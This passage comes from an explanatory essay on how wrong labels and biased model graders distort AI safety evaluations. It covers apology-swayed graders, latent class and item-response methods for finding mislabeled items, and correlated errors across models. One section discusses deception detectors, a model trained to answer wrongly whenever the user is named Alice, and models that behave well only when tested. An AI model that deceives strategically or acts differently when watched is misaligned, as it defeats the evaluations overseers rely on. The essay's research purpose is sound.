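Writing style can matter even more than dialect. In *Safer or Luckier?*, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) took replies to unsafe requests, such as one for tweets claiming that chemtrails are real, and added an opening line in which the chatbot apologizes and says it can't respond. They left the rest of each reply unchanged, including the harmful content, and asked 11 model graders which version was safer. The right answer was always a tie, but GPT-4 Turbo preferred the apologetic version almost every time. Command R, from another company, clearly tended to prefer the version without the apology.

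The effect was smaller when the graders compared replies from two different models, but adding the apology to one model's replies still changed its win rate by up to 15 percentage points, enough to decide many comparisons. Graders that agreed more with human raters weren't reliably less affected. These graders date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may do better, but the grader in the institutes' joint test was misled by warnings in much the same way.

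A grader might also favor models related to itself. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) calls it a conflict of interest when a company uses one of its models to judge the safety of another. The institutes avoided this problem by choosing a grader from a different family. In the hallucination study, however, neither Llama-3-8B nor Gemma was most lenient toward its own answers. Llama missed 63% of the hallucinations in its own answers, which was between its miss rates for Gemma's and Mistral's. Two small models are too few to settle whether graders favor related models, but without a measurement, a shared family is only weak evidence of bias.

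### Labels for deception

In *strategic deception*, a model systematically tries to give someone a false belief to bring about some outcome. A detector for this would be useful because a model that behaves well only when tested could pass most other evaluations. But testing a detector requires examples that people can confidently label as deceptive or honest. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue that researchers don't yet have the examples they need.

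One difficulty is telling whether a model misleads strategically or by reflex. Researchers have trained a model to give wrong answers whenever the user's name is Alice. Its answers are misleading, but they may be a reflex, like an opossum playing dead, rather than part of a plan. To find out, an evaluator would have to change what the model has reason to think about Alice and see whether its behavior changes to match.

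Role-play causes a different problem. In one prompt from MASK, a test of honesty, the model is a secret service agent hiding a security incident from the president. Gemini 2.5 Pro assured the president that everything was secure, but surrounded the line with descriptions of its rigid posture and steady voice, as if writing a novel. MASK's rules would label this dishonest, though a novelist whose character lies isn't deceiving the reader. When Smith and colleagues asked Gemini who would write such prompts, it often guessed an AI safety researcher, a guess it rarely made for prompts from real users. They say it is still unclear whether a model is aware that it is role-playing.

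A prompt can also change what the model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another company, and Gemini then said that it was. They conclude that Gemini had probably come to believe this, because it was hard to talk out of the claim, whereas in the MASK scenes a simple request to stop role-playing almost always worked. Someone who knows the truth might still label the claim a lie.

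These labeling mistakes could reverse a comparison between detectors. Suppose 100 transcripts are labeled "deceptive", but 70 are role-play and only 30 are strategic deception. A detector that flags only strategic deception would catch 30% of the transcripts, while one that flags only role-play would catch 70% and appear better, even though it detects no strategic deception.

Other labels have similar problems. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and when that text states a plan to deceive, labeling the answer deceptive is fairly safe. But if evaluators rely on the text alone, they will label an answer honest whenever the model deceives without writing down its plan, much as a hospital that draws blood only after a low oximeter reading never finds the patients whose reading was falsely high. Evaluators could instead label statements the model knows are false, but they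 would still need to know what the model believes. Training a false belief into a model seems more promising, but researchers then have to check that the model holds it.

People usually infer an animal's beliefs from its behavior by assuming that it wants food or safety. With a language model, both the beliefs and the wants are uncertain, and in a plain conversation its only actions are more statements. Smith and colleagues think that agents, which also run programs and change files, may give clearer evidence. They also allow that the question of what a current model believes may sometimes have no definite answer, in which case there would be no correct label.

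### Is it enough for labels to be consistent?

Safety labels are hard to check, but they may only need to be consistent. A bathroom scale that always reads two kilograms too high still shows whether someone has lost weight.

Consistent labels are enough for some purposes. Where reasonable people disagree, as they do about financial advice, a company can choose a rule, publish it and apply it to every model. The labels then measure how often each model follows the rule, and nobody needs to prove that the rule is the only correct one. Consistent labels can also be enough to rank two models if the grader's error rates are the same for both, as they are when label errors are random.

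A grader that errs consistently isn't enough when the result has to meet a fixed limit, as with thresholds for dangerous capabilities. If the limit is 1% harmful replies, a grader that always misses half of them will pass a model whose true rate is 1.8%, because the measured rate will be 0.9%.

A consistent grader can also mislead when the models change. Suppose 10% of a chatbot's replies are harmful, and the grader catches all of them. The next version is just as harmful but opens half of its harmful replies with a warning, and the same grader misses 60% of the ones with warnings. The measured rate falls to 7%, although the true rate is still 10%. Training the chatbot to score well with this grader will probably make such warnings more common.

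Readers can also mistake high consistency scores for accuracy. In *Dialectal Toxicity Detection*, Faisal, Rahman and Anastasopoulos (2024) had three small models rate how toxic statements were in 60 language varieties. The models averaged 96% for consistency across dialects and 99% across languages, but agreed with the human labels only 49% of the time. The consistency scores measured how little accuracy varied, so a grader that was wrong half the time in every dialect would have scored 100%.

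Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that GPT-4o mini was even more consistent, giving the same safety verdict, presumably "safe", on every piece of advice in all six languages. It had also written all the advice. A grader that labels everything safe would be perfectly consistent whether or not its labels were correct, as would an oximeter stuck at 97%.

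## Whether errors in the reference can be inferred from the evaluation's own data

People found most of the wrong labels described so far by going back to the questions, the code or the scientific literature, which takes a lot of expert time. It would take much less of it to work out how many labels are wrong from the labels and system answers the evaluation already has.

Errors in the reference cannot be inferred from the evaluation's own data if each item has one label and only one system is tested. Suppose a system's answers match the answer key on 90 of 100 yes-or-no items. The 10 mismatches could be the system's errors, the key's errors or a mix of both.

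1. On each of the 10 items where they differ, either the system or the key is wrong, and the records don't show which.
2. On each of the 90 items where they match, they are both right or both wrong, and the records look the same either way.
3. The key could therefore be wrong on none of the items, on all 100, or on any number in between.
4. A bigger test would measure the 90% agreement more precisely, but the range of possible error rates for the key would stay just as wide.

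The answer key's error rate is not *identifiable*, because more than one value fits the data. Reporting that the system is 90% accurate assumes that the key is perfect. An expert could often settle a disagreement between the system and the key by reading the question, but the expert's knowledge is not in the records.

The key and the system disagree on 10 of the 100 items, so their error rates must add up to at least 10%, and at least one of them must be wrong on 5% of the items or more. This conclusion requires no assumptions, but to learn more, an evaluator needs more raters, some assumptions, or both.

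### Counting knowns and unknowns

A *rater* here is anything that gives a verdict on every item, such as a grader, an answer key or an oximeter. Medical statisticians have been estimating raters' error rates without a reference standard since the 1970s. They mostly use *latent class models*, which assume each item belongs to a hidden class, such as "harmful" or "safe", and that the raters' verdicts depend on that class.

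Two raters giving yes-or-no verdicts can produce four patterns: yes-yes, yes-no, no-yes and no-no. The four shares add up to 100%, so only three are independent. But there are five unknowns: the true share of "yes" items and each rater's sensitivity and specificity. With a third rater, there are seven independent shares and seven unknowns.

| Raters | Observed shares | Unknowns if errors are independent | Unknowns if errors may be shared |
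|---|---|---|---|
| Two, in one population | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| Two, in two populations with the same error rates | 6 | 6 | 8 |
| Three, in one population | 7 | 7 | 15 |
| Four, in one population | 15 | 9 | 31 |

As in the formulas for apparent accuracy, independence means that, given the true answer, a mistake by one rater doesn't make a mistake by another more likely. Without this assumption, adding raters never solves the problem, because J raters give 2^J − 1 observed shares but 2^(J+1) − 1 unknowns, about twice as many.

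Three graders are enough if their errors are independent. Suppose graders A, B and C each judge 800 replies, half of them harmful, and each grader is equally accurate on harmful and safe replies.

| Verdicts | Replies |
|---|---|
| All three agree | 430 |
| A differs from B and C | 70 |
| B differs from A and C | 150 |
| C differs from A and B | 150 |

Two graders agree when both are right or both are wrong. If their accuracies are a and b, they agree on a share ab + (1 − a)(1 − b) of the replies, which can be rearranged as

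2 × agreement − 1 = (2a − 1)(2b − 1)

A and B agree on 580 of the 800 replies, or 72.5%, and so do A and C. B and C agree on 500, or 62.5%. Multiplying the equations for the two pairs that include A, and dividing by the equation for B and C, leaves only A's accuracy:

(2a − 1)² = (0.45 × 0.45) / 0.25 = 0.81

So we can infer, without looking up any true labels, that A is right 95% of the time and B and C are each right 75% of the time. A and B alone would not be enough, because their 72.5% agreement would also fit accuracies of 100% and 72.5%, or 83.5% each.

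The square root has a negative solution too, in which A is right 5% of the time and B and C 25%. Three raters who are usually wrong would produce the same table, so the method also has to assume that raters do better than chance. That assumption is usually safe for a test as a whole, but less so for a hard question with a tempting wrong answer, because most raters may choose it.

Pepe and Janes (2007), in *Insights into latent class analysis of diagnostic test performance*, derive the formulas for three tests without my example's simplifying assumptions. They warn that the estimates "clearly have no basis" when the errors aren't independent.

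### Dawid and Skene's procedure

Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, developed a procedure that works with any number of raters and categories. They wanted to estimate how often individual doctors made errors in recording patients' histories when nobody knew the true answers. Applied to the three graders, it goes like this:

1. Take the majority verdict on each reply as a first guess at the truth.
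2. Work out how often each grader matches that guess.
3. Use those accuracies to calculate, for each reply, the probability that the majority is right. A reliable grader's verdict counts for more than an unreliable one's.
4. Recalculate the graders' accuracies using the new probabilities, and repeat until the numbers stop changing.

| Round | Accuracy of A | Accuracy of B and C | Chance that B and C are right when A disagrees with both |
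|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91.3% | 81.3% | 64% |
| 2 | 90.8% | 77.9% | 56% |
| 3 | 91.3% | 76.9% | 52% |
| 4 | 91.8% | 76.6% | 49% |
| Final | 95.0% | 75.0% | 32% |

Because B and C often disagree with each other, the procedure gradually gives them less weight. By the fourth round, A outweighs B and C even when they agree against it. The last few points of accuracy take many more rounds, which fits Dawid and Skene's description of the method as "slow but sure".

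Their full version estimates separate error rates for each true category, so it can use raters who are biased but predictable. If a grader marks nearly everything "harmful", its rare "safe" verdicts can be very informative. *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation* (Passonneau and Carpenter, 2014) gives an example in which two of three raters put an item in category 1, but the model gives that category a probability of only 11%. The probability is low because only a fifth of all items belong in category 1 and the two raters who chose it often do so by mistake.

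Passonneau and Carpenter applied the model to online workers' judgments of a word's sense in a sentence, with up to 25 workers per sentence. It labeled many sentences with high confidence, even for words on which trained annotators had agreed poorly, at less than half the cost. But the model calculates its confidence from the same assumptions as its labels. If the workers tended to misread a sentence in the same way, the model would assign the wrong label with high confidence. Passonneau and Carpenter describe this happening in another project, where annotators looking for names in text tended to miss the same hard ones.

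### A second population instead of a third rater

An evaluator with only two raters can also get enough equations by having them rate two populations. *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests* (Hui and Walter, 1980) showed this with two skin tests for tuberculosis, the established Mantoux test and the newer Tine test.

| Result | School district | Sanatorium |
|---|---|---|
| Both positive | 14 | 887 |
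| Only Mantoux positive | 4 | 31 |
| Only Tine positive | 9 | 37 |
| Both negative | 528 | 367 |

Hardly anyone in the school district had tuberculosis, so when the Mantoux and Tine tests disagreed there, the positive one was usually wrong. Most people in the sanatorium had it, so the negative one was more often wrong. Comparing the two groups makes it possible to separate false positives from false negatives. Hui and Walter estimated that Mantoux missed 3.4% of cases and had a false positive rate of 0.7%, while Tine missed 3.1% and had a false positive rate of 1.6%.

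They compared the miss rates with results from 362 patients whose tuberculosis had been confirmed by growing the bacteria in a laboratory. The rates matched well, with Mantoux missing 3.0% of those patients and Tine 3.3%. But the comparison couldn't check the false positive rates, and the confirmed cases came from the same research as the sanatorium data.

Hui and Walter consider it reasonable to assume independent errors when two tests work in unrelated ways, such as an X-ray and a blood test. Their own example uses two skin tests on the arm, which are related, so the assumption is doubtful there, even though the method estimated the miss rates well.

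The method also assumes that each test has the same error rates in both populations. Hui and Walter suggest using men and women, or different age groups, as the two populations. Using light-skinned and dark-skinned patients to evaluate two oximeters would violate this assumption, because the oximeters' error rates differ between those groups.

Suppose two oximeters make independent errors, and each catches 90% of low-oxygen cases in light skin and 70% in dark skin, with false alarms for 5% of other patients in both groups. Half of the light-skinned patients have low oxygen, perhaps because they are in intensive care, and 5% of the dark-skinned patients do. Hui and Walter's equations then give a sensitivity of 91% for everybody, which hides the oximeters' lower sensitivity in dark skin. They also put the share of dark-skinned patients with low oxygen at 2.9% instead of 5%. Nothing would look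 wrong, because six unknowns can fit six observed shares exactly.

Even when the equations have a solution, the data may provide very little information about it. *When Do Latent Class Models Overstate Accuracy for Binary Classifiers?* (Spencer, 2008) describes a study that treated judges and juries as two raters of guilt. It used 411 American trials from the 1950s, with burglary and car theft as the two populations. The study estimated a 0% chance that a judge would convict an innocent defendant, with a standard error of 40 percentage points.

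### Three oximeters that agree

Suppose a hospital tries to check its oximeters by comparing three brands on 1,000 dark-skinned patients, 200 of whom have low oxygen. All three brands use a red LED and similar calibration curves. They miss the same 60 cases and raise no false alarms. The hospital then adds a fourth rater, an arterial blood test that is always right.

| Three oximeters | Blood test | Patients |
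|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | 140 |
| Acceptable | Low | 60 |
| Acceptable | Acceptable | 800 |

A latent class model that assumes independent errors can fit this table perfectly. In the fitted model, 140 patients have low oxygen, the oximeters are never wrong, and the blood test raises false alarms for 60 of the other 860 patients, or 7.0%. A perfect detector had the same apparent false alarm rate when a single oximeter was the reference, so adding two more oximeters made no difference.

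The model assumes that the oximeters err independently, which rules out the true explanation, that they share a fault. If each oximeter independently missed 30% of cases, all three would miss the same patient only 2.7% of the time, or about 5 of the 200 patients rather than 60. Under the model, their agreement on 60 patients therefore counts as overwhelming evidence against the one blood test. Adding a fourth and fifth oximeter with the same fault would make that evidence appear even stronger.

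Real oximeters also make random errors of their own, so they wouldn't agree this closely. The model would then estimate their accuracy as slightly below 100%, but would still attribute most of the 60 disagreements to errors in the blood test.

Spencer describes a survey in which researchers asked 954 University of Maryland graduates in three different ways whether they had ever received a failing or near-failing grade, and then checked the university's records. For two of the questions, a latent class model estimated that only 1% to 2% of the graduates who had received such a grade denied it. According to the records, about 25% did. People who deny a bad grade in one answer are likely to deny it in the next, so the model counted their consistent false answers as true.

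For three hearing tests on 666 people, the latent class model likewise estimated false positive rates of 13%, 13% and 31%, while a reference standard gave 40%, 36% and 54%. Spencer explains that, under fairly general conditions, fitting such a model in effect defines the hidden classes to make the raters look as accurate as possible. Those classes may not be the ones the researchers care about. If several model graders all judge a reply by whether it opens with a warning, the hidden classes may be "has a warning" and "has no warning", even though the researchers call them "safe" and "harmful".

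### Models that fit equally well

The statistical model can allow for shared errors, but errors can be shared in many ways, and the data often can't show which is right. *A Cautionary Note on the Robustness of Latent Class Models* (Albert and Dodd, 2004) showed that choosing the wrong one biases the estimates of sensitivity, specificity and prevalence. With only a few tests, the usual checks of model fit may not reveal the mistake.

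The table of 800 replies shows how this can happen. All three of these explanations reproduce its counts exactly.

| Assumption about errors | Accuracy of A | Accuracy of B and C | Who is right when A disagrees with both |
|---|---|---|---|
| The graders err independently | 95% | 75% | Usually A |
| A is never wrong, and B and C err together slightly more often than by chance | 100% | 72.5% | Always A |
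| No two graders are ever wrong about the same reply | 91.3% | 81.3% | Always B and C |

More raters would help rule out some explanations, but it may take a great many. *Latent Class Analysis* (Koukounari, Jamil and colleagues, 2021) reviews two common ways of modeling shared errors. One assumes that some patients are harder for every test to classify, and the other assumes that every test is certain to classify some patients correctly. The two approaches can give substantially different error rates, and telling them apart is typically very difficult with ten tests or fewer. Few medical studies have that many tests. AI evaluations can easily collect answers from dozens of models, but this helps less if the models make the same mistakes.

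Van Smeden, Oberski and colleagues (2016) report in *Problems in detecting misfit of latent class models in diagnostic research* that checking whether independence holds at all is also unreliable. The oximeter example is an extreme case, since the wrong model fits it perfectly.

Knowing in advance which tests share errors helps much more. In *Latent Class Log‐Linear Models for Estimating Diagnostic Test Accuracy*, Okkaoglu, Welton and colleagues (2026) simulated studies based on real tests for diseases such as HIV and tuberculosis. Specifying which pairs of tests had related errors gave substantially better estimates than assuming independence. When the model had to infer the pairs from the data, it did reasonably well in simple cases but often failed to settle on an answer in complex ones. Researchers can sometimes identify the pairs from biology, for instance because two tests detect related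 antibodies, but developers rarely have such clear grounds for saying which language models share a misconception.

Albert and Dodd later found a way to reduce the problem using some outside evidence. According to a summary by the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), knowing the true status of even a small percentage of patients makes the estimates insensitive to the model's assumptions about shared errors.

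### How often language models make the same mistakes

Language models often make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured this on two public leaderboards. On one, 71 models answered 14,042 questions with four options each. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. On the other leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% at random. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies.

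Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend among 130 models. They measured similarity as

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

where expected agreement is how often two models with the same accuracies would agree if their errors were independent. A value of 0 means no more agreement than that. Similarity rose with accuracy, even between models from different developers.

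Both studies used answer keys to decide when a model was wrong, and wrong keys can make independent models look as if they share errors. For example, two models might each have a true accuracy of 95% and err independently on 1,000 four-option questions, 50 of which have a wrong key. On most of those 50, both models give the right answer and are marked wrong for it. Across all the questions that both appear to miss, they give the same answer 91% of the time. On the same test, two independent models with a true accuracy of 50% would give the same answer on only 35% of the questions both appear to miss. Wrong keys alone could therefore make models' errors seem more alike as accuracy rises.

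Wrong answer keys can't explain everything Kim and colleagues found. On the larger leaderboard, every pair of models agreed on wrong answers more often than expected from random choice, including pairs of weak models, for which wrong keys make little difference. Some wrong options are also more tempting than others, and would attract people too. The finding that models share errors seems solid, but how fast shared errors increase as models improve is less certain.

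The same ambiguity affects individual questions. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) reports that 37 models all missed the same 160 questions in MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU with more than 12,000 questions. On some of the 160, all 37 chose the same option. A shared misconception or a wrong answer key would explain these identical answers equally well. Dawid and Skene's procedure, with the key included as one more rater, would probably choose the models' answer every time.

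The problem persists with more recent models. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared GPT-4.1 with three Claude models on 46 GPQA questions, and all four models' answers differed from the key on six of them. When GPT-4.1 and a Claude model chose the same wrong option, both tended to be confident in it. The sample was small and exploratory, and the paper lists flawed questions among the possible causes.

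A majority vote of many models can be less accurate than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, although at least one model was right on 98.4%. The paper concludes that no method of combining the answers without labels can recover the models' collective knowledge. That conclusion is too strong because it is based on a majority vote. A method like Dawid and Skene's might have given the best model more weight, although shared errors could also have led it to give more weight to the wrong models.

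Shared errors also distort scores when one model grades another. Kim and colleagues found that using a model's answers as the answer key inflates the scores of less accurate models, because they share many of its mistakes, and lowers the scores of more accurate ones. In one of Goel and colleagues' examples, a large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's open-ended answers correct and 67% of a Llama model's. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, graded with an answer key, the small Qwen model scored 41% and the Llama model 51%.

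### What disagreement can prove

Another approach uses the verdicts to rule out some error rates, without estimating the actual ones. Corrada-Emmanuel (2025), in *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges*, starts from the fact that if two judges disagree on a question with one right answer, at least one of them is wrong. The aim is an alarm that goes off only when at least one judge must have fallen below a required accuracy. It doesn't assume that errors are independent, because it considers every possible answer key, including those under which the judges share errors.

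In the paper's example, two judges, GPT-4 and a panel of human researchers, compare 25 pairs of chatbot replies. For each pair, a judge could prefer reply a or b, or call a tie. One judge chose a 5 times, b 10 times and a tie 10 times. The other chose a 4 times, b 18 times and a tie 3 times. If the true key contained 8 ties, the second judge could have been right on at most 3 of them, or 38%. The method repeats this kind of check for all 351 ways a 25-item key could divide into a's, b's and ties. Corrada-Emmanuel concludes that at least one judge must be less than 50% accurate on some verdict, and a companion paper, *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts and Its Role in AI Safety* (2025), puts the limit at about 46%.

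The published counts don't support either figure. With an answer key of 6 a's, 14 b's and 5 ties, the first judge could be right on at least 71% of each kind of item and the second on at least 60%, even when we match their verdicts pair by pair.

The correct limit follows from the smaller of the two judges' counts for each label, which is 4 for a, 10 for b and 3 for ties, or 17 in total. If both judges must be right on at least a share t of each kind of item, the key can contain at most 4/t a's, 10/t b's and 3/t ties, or 17/t items in all. The key has 25 items, so t can be at most 68%, or 67% because each kind must have a whole number of items. The alarm is therefore justified only if the required share is above 67%.

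The idea still holds after the correction, but it proves less than the paper suggests. Measured against human experts' votes, one judge was right on only 25% of the a's and the other on only 14% of the ties. Both would have failed a 50% requirement, but the alarm would not have gone off.

Even a justified alarm doesn't identify which judge is wrong. Corrada-Emmanuel suggests treating the answer key as one more test taker. The alarm can then go off when two judges are compatible with each other but not with the key, in which case either the key or the judges could be wrong. The method also can't detect an error when every rater agrees on the same wrong answer. Three oximeters that miss the same 60 patients never disagree, so without the blood test the alarm wouldn't go off, however strict the requirement.

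## Finding wrong labels from the pattern of models' answers

Developers can find many wrong labels without first estimating how many there are. They only need a list of suspect questions for someone to check, most doubtful first. Dozens of models have answered most well-known evaluations, and their answers are often sufficient to make this list.

The main sign of a wrong label is that strong models agree with it less often than weak models do. The overall rate of disagreement is less informative, because models also miss hard questions. The table gives invented figures for two four-option questions on which 15% of models match the answer key.

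| Models | Hard question, right key | Question with a wrong key |
|---|---|---|
| Weakest third | 5% | 25% |
| Middle third | 10% | 15% |
| Strongest third | 30% | 5% |

On a hard question with a correct key, most weak models choose a tempting wrong option, and stronger models do better. On a question with a wrong key, weak models match the key about as often as they would by guessing, while the strongest rarely match it because they choose the right answer instead. OpenAI used a similar clue in its audit of SWE-bench Verified, starting with the tasks that a capable model kept failing.

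In *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to nine evaluations. On a sound test, models that get one question right tend to do well on the others, so the team looked for questions that broke this pattern. Experts then reviewed the 50 most suspicious questions in each evaluation. In the evaluation where the method worked best, 42 of the 50 had real flaws. For one school math question, the grading program accepted the correct answer, "$7", but rejected "$7.00".

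One of the nine was AIR-Bench, a safety test. One of its prompts, written in Australian slang, asks for a graphic-novel character who is a scheming South Asian "bird" (a woman) and a technology entrepreneur. The prompt tests whether models will write a negative stereotype of a woman. Models that missed the slang and wrote about an actual bird got better safety scores.

### A curve for each question

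Item response theory, which psychologists developed for human exams, describes how the chance of answering a question correctly depends on ability. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, used it to look for wrong labels among 20,986 items from seven evaluations. In four, the task is to choose the best of two or more replies, and the other three consist of multiple-choice science and math questions. They used answers from 114 models dating from 2023 to 2026.

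For each item, they modeled the chance P that a model's answer matches the label:

P = c + (d − c) / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

- θ is the model's ability, which is the same for every item.
- b is the item's difficulty, the ability at which the curve is halfway between its two ends.
- a is its discrimination, which sets how steep the curve is.
- c is the chance that a very weak model matches the label, often by guessing.
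- d is the ceiling, the chance that an extremely strong model matches it.

With a ceiling of one, the curve climbs toward 100% as ability increases. With a ceiling of zero, it falls toward 0%, as one would expect if the label is wrong. Land and Bikel's procedure compares the two:

1. Remove items on which every generative model gave the same answer, or on which the most common answer was tied or invalid. This left 19,164.
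2. Estimate each model's ability from the 16,300 items on which better models clearly tended to match the label more often.
3. Keep those abilities fixed and fit two curves to every item, one with d = 1 and one with d = 0.
4. Flag the item if the curve with d = 0 fits better, and rank the flagged items by how much better it fits.

For the question with the wrong key in the table, a curve with a ceiling of one can't fall, so its best fit is a flat line at 15%. A curve with a ceiling of zero can follow the drop from 25% to 5%. With 114 models, the falling curve makes the observed answers about 25 times as probable as the flat one does, but with 15 models the ratio is only about 1.5, which is weak evidence.

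For a hard but correctly labeled problem from the MATH test, a rising curve fits better than a falling one, which is the normal pattern. For a mislabeled programming item from RewardBench, the falling curve fits much better. The task was to average the whole numbers in a range and round to the nearest whole number, and the two candidate replies differed only in how they rounded. The label is wrong because the reply labeled better always rounds down. For the numbers 2 to 5, whose average is 3.5, it gives 3 and the other reply gives 4.

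The method flagged 874 items, of which 81% were mislabeled or subjective (either answer was acceptable), compared with 3% of unflagged items. Among the top 200, 95% were mislabeled, not counting subjective items. Ranking items by how often the ten strongest models disagreed with the label was much simpler and did nearly as well, at 91.5%. Counting disagreement among all models equally gave 73.5%.

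The method missed a large share of the known faults. It left more than 18,000 items unflagged, and 3% of those, about 550, were faulty, compared with about 710 faulty items among those it flagged.

Some labels had stayed wrong through several successive tests. One calculus problem asks how far a hawk's falling prey travels, and the correct answer is 209.1 meters. MMLU-Pro turned the problem into a multiple-choice question and recorded the answer as 198.7. JudgeBench then took the question from MMLU-Pro and labeled a reply that gave 198.7 as the better of two.

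### How far to trust the flags

Land and Bikel couldn't have people review about 20,000 items, so the percentages above rest mostly on the verdicts of GPT-5.4, which read strong models' arguments for and against each label and decided whether the label was right. The detector flagged labels that strong models rejected. If those models shared a misconception, it could flag a correct label, and GPT-5.4, also a strong model, might well agree. Leaving GPT-5.4 out of the 114 models hardly changed the ranking, but the other models may share its mistakes.

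Land and Bikel also read the most strongly flagged items themselves, except those in GPQA. They found that GPT-5.4 sometimes upheld a label when neither answer was clearly better. In one case, it upheld a wrong label after apparently relying on other models' miscounts of palindromes. Such mistakes make the detector look slightly worse than it is, but they also show that the labels used to test it contained errors.

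Experts who can't see the original label provide a better check. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (Philippov, Salman and colleagues, 2026) studies the task of choosing which dictionary sense of a word fits a sentence. The team flagged 363 of 4,917 items, mainly because at least six of eight versions of GPT-5.5 gave answers that didn't match the label. Three lexicographers then judged each flagged item independently, without knowing which sense was the original label or which the models had chosen. They changed 211 labels, removed 56 items and kept the other 96 unchanged.

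So most of the flags were justified, although the screen highlighted the senses that earlier annotators and models had found plausible, which may have influenced the lexicographers. The process could also correct only labels that models disagreed with, because nobody reviewed the 4,554 labels that the models had mostly accepted.

Land and Bikel assumed that every GPQA answer key was right, because the questions are too specialized for them to judge. The method flagged six of the 165 GPQA items, so all six counted as false alarms. The keys for those items may be right, since GPQA's wrong options are meant to be tempting, and strong models may settle on one that weak models choose only by chance. But a wrong key would produce the same pattern. Although six items make little difference to the overall figures, the study can't show how well the method works on questions that only specialists can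 check, where it would be most useful.

Before fitting the curves, Land and Bikel removed 27 items on which every generative model disagreed with the label. They inspected these by hand and judged 22 to be mislabeled and 5 subjective. They also removed about 1,660 items on which every generative model agreed with the label. More than half of the items removed for unanimous answers came from safety tests, which probably contain many easy cases. If any of the labels that every model agreed with are wrong, the models' answers contain no sign of it.

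A wrong label can even look correct if strong models share its mistake and weak models answer at random, because agreement with the label then rises with ability, as it does on a hard question with a correct label. Adding models helps only if some of them don't make the mistake. Truong and colleagues recommend 60 to 80 models from at least ten organizations. In Land and Bikel's tests, the share of mislabeled items in the top 100 fell from 98% with all 114 models to 85% with 15 and 71% with seven.

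The method also assumes that one number can describe a model's ability. This is doubtful for safety, where a model that knows more isn't necessarily safer. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) describes three abilities behind models' results on safety tests, and warns that a model can improve on one test by getting worse on another. A safety label could then look wrong just because its item measures a different ability from the other items.

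### Models that agree with wrong labels

Once developers have a list of wrong labels, they can also use it to check whether a model was trained on the test. A model that matches the wrong labels unusually often may have seen them in training, just as two students who make the same odd mistakes may have copied from each other.

Six of Land and Bikel's 114 models were reward models. On the tests that compare replies, one of them, Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B, matched 78% of the labels flagged as wrong, compared with 38% for its peers. If 5% of a test's labels were wrong, that difference alone would add two points to the model's score.

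This doesn't prove that the model trained on the test labels. Its developers used about 40 million comparisons from public sources, which could have included test items, but they haven't released the data. They may also have chosen training data or model versions that did well on these tests. Or the model may have learned the same crude preference that produced the labels, such as one for longer replies.

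Rewording the questions could help separate these explanations. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) compares models' answers to an item's original wording and to a paraphrase. A model that has memorized the item should do better on the original, while a general preference for long replies should affect both versions.

### Confident learning

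Confident learning needs only one trained classifier instead of a large panel of models. Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019) describe the method in *Confident Learning*, and a later study used it to find label errors in ten well-known test sets. Suppose a set of photographs has the labels "leopard" and "jaguar". For each photograph, the classifier is trained on other photographs and then estimates how likely this one is to show each animal. If its average estimate for "jaguar" is 70% among photographs labeled "jaguar", 70% becomes the threshold for that label. A photograph labeled "leopard" that gets 85% for "jaguar" is above the threshold, so its label is suspect.

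Each label has its own threshold because a classifier may be generally more confident about one animal than another. Counting the suspected wrong labels also gives an estimate of how often each kind of mistake occurs. In ImageNet, for example, an estimated 645 pictures of missiles had the broader label "projectile".

The method assumes that the chance of a label error depends only on the true category. For example, a photograph of a leopard must be equally likely to be labeled "jaguar" whether it is sharp or blurred. This assumption is often roughly true, but the classifier can also learn a regular mistake from the labels and then agree with the wrong labels. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) found that the errors confident learning identified in CIFAR-10 didn't match the ones people recognized.

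### Duplicate questions and broken rules

Some wrong labels contradict other labels in the same test. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *OpenTWBench (Open Taiwan Benchmark)*, collected fifteen years of Taiwan's national exams and found 31,312 groups of repeated questions. The official answers appeared to conflict in 27 groups, but when the researchers checked these by hand, they found only two real conflicts. Most of the others involved missing figures or trivial differences in spacing and punctuation.

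Comparing duplicate questions by the letter of the correct option can produce false conflicts when the options appear in a different order. In another Taiwanese test, this method gave 322 apparent conflicts, but only one remained when the researchers compared the text of the answers. Agreement between duplicates is also weak evidence that a key is right, because if the examiners reused a question along with its old answer, any mistake would appear in both years.

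A model's answers to different questions can contradict each other. In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) tested models against rules that the right answers must obey. For example, if a model gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the World Cup, it must give the team at least a 50% chance of getting through the group stage. If it doesn't, at least one forecast is wrong, though the rule can't show which. GPT-3.5 sometimes became more likely to grant a suspect bail when the researchers added crimes to the suspect's record.

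The pattern of a model's answers can reveal errors even when no person could supply the right answer. For example, rotating or mirroring a chess position without pawns doesn't change who is winning, provided neither side can castle. Fluri and colleagues tested Leela Chess Zero, a program that plays far better than any human, on 200,000 such positions. In about 180 of them, its evaluation changed by more than a quarter of the range between certain loss and certain win.

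Developers can apply the same kind of rule to their labels. Gemini's safety verdicts on a financial reply and its Hindi translation conflicted, which broke such a rule.

### Which checks could have exposed the oximeter error

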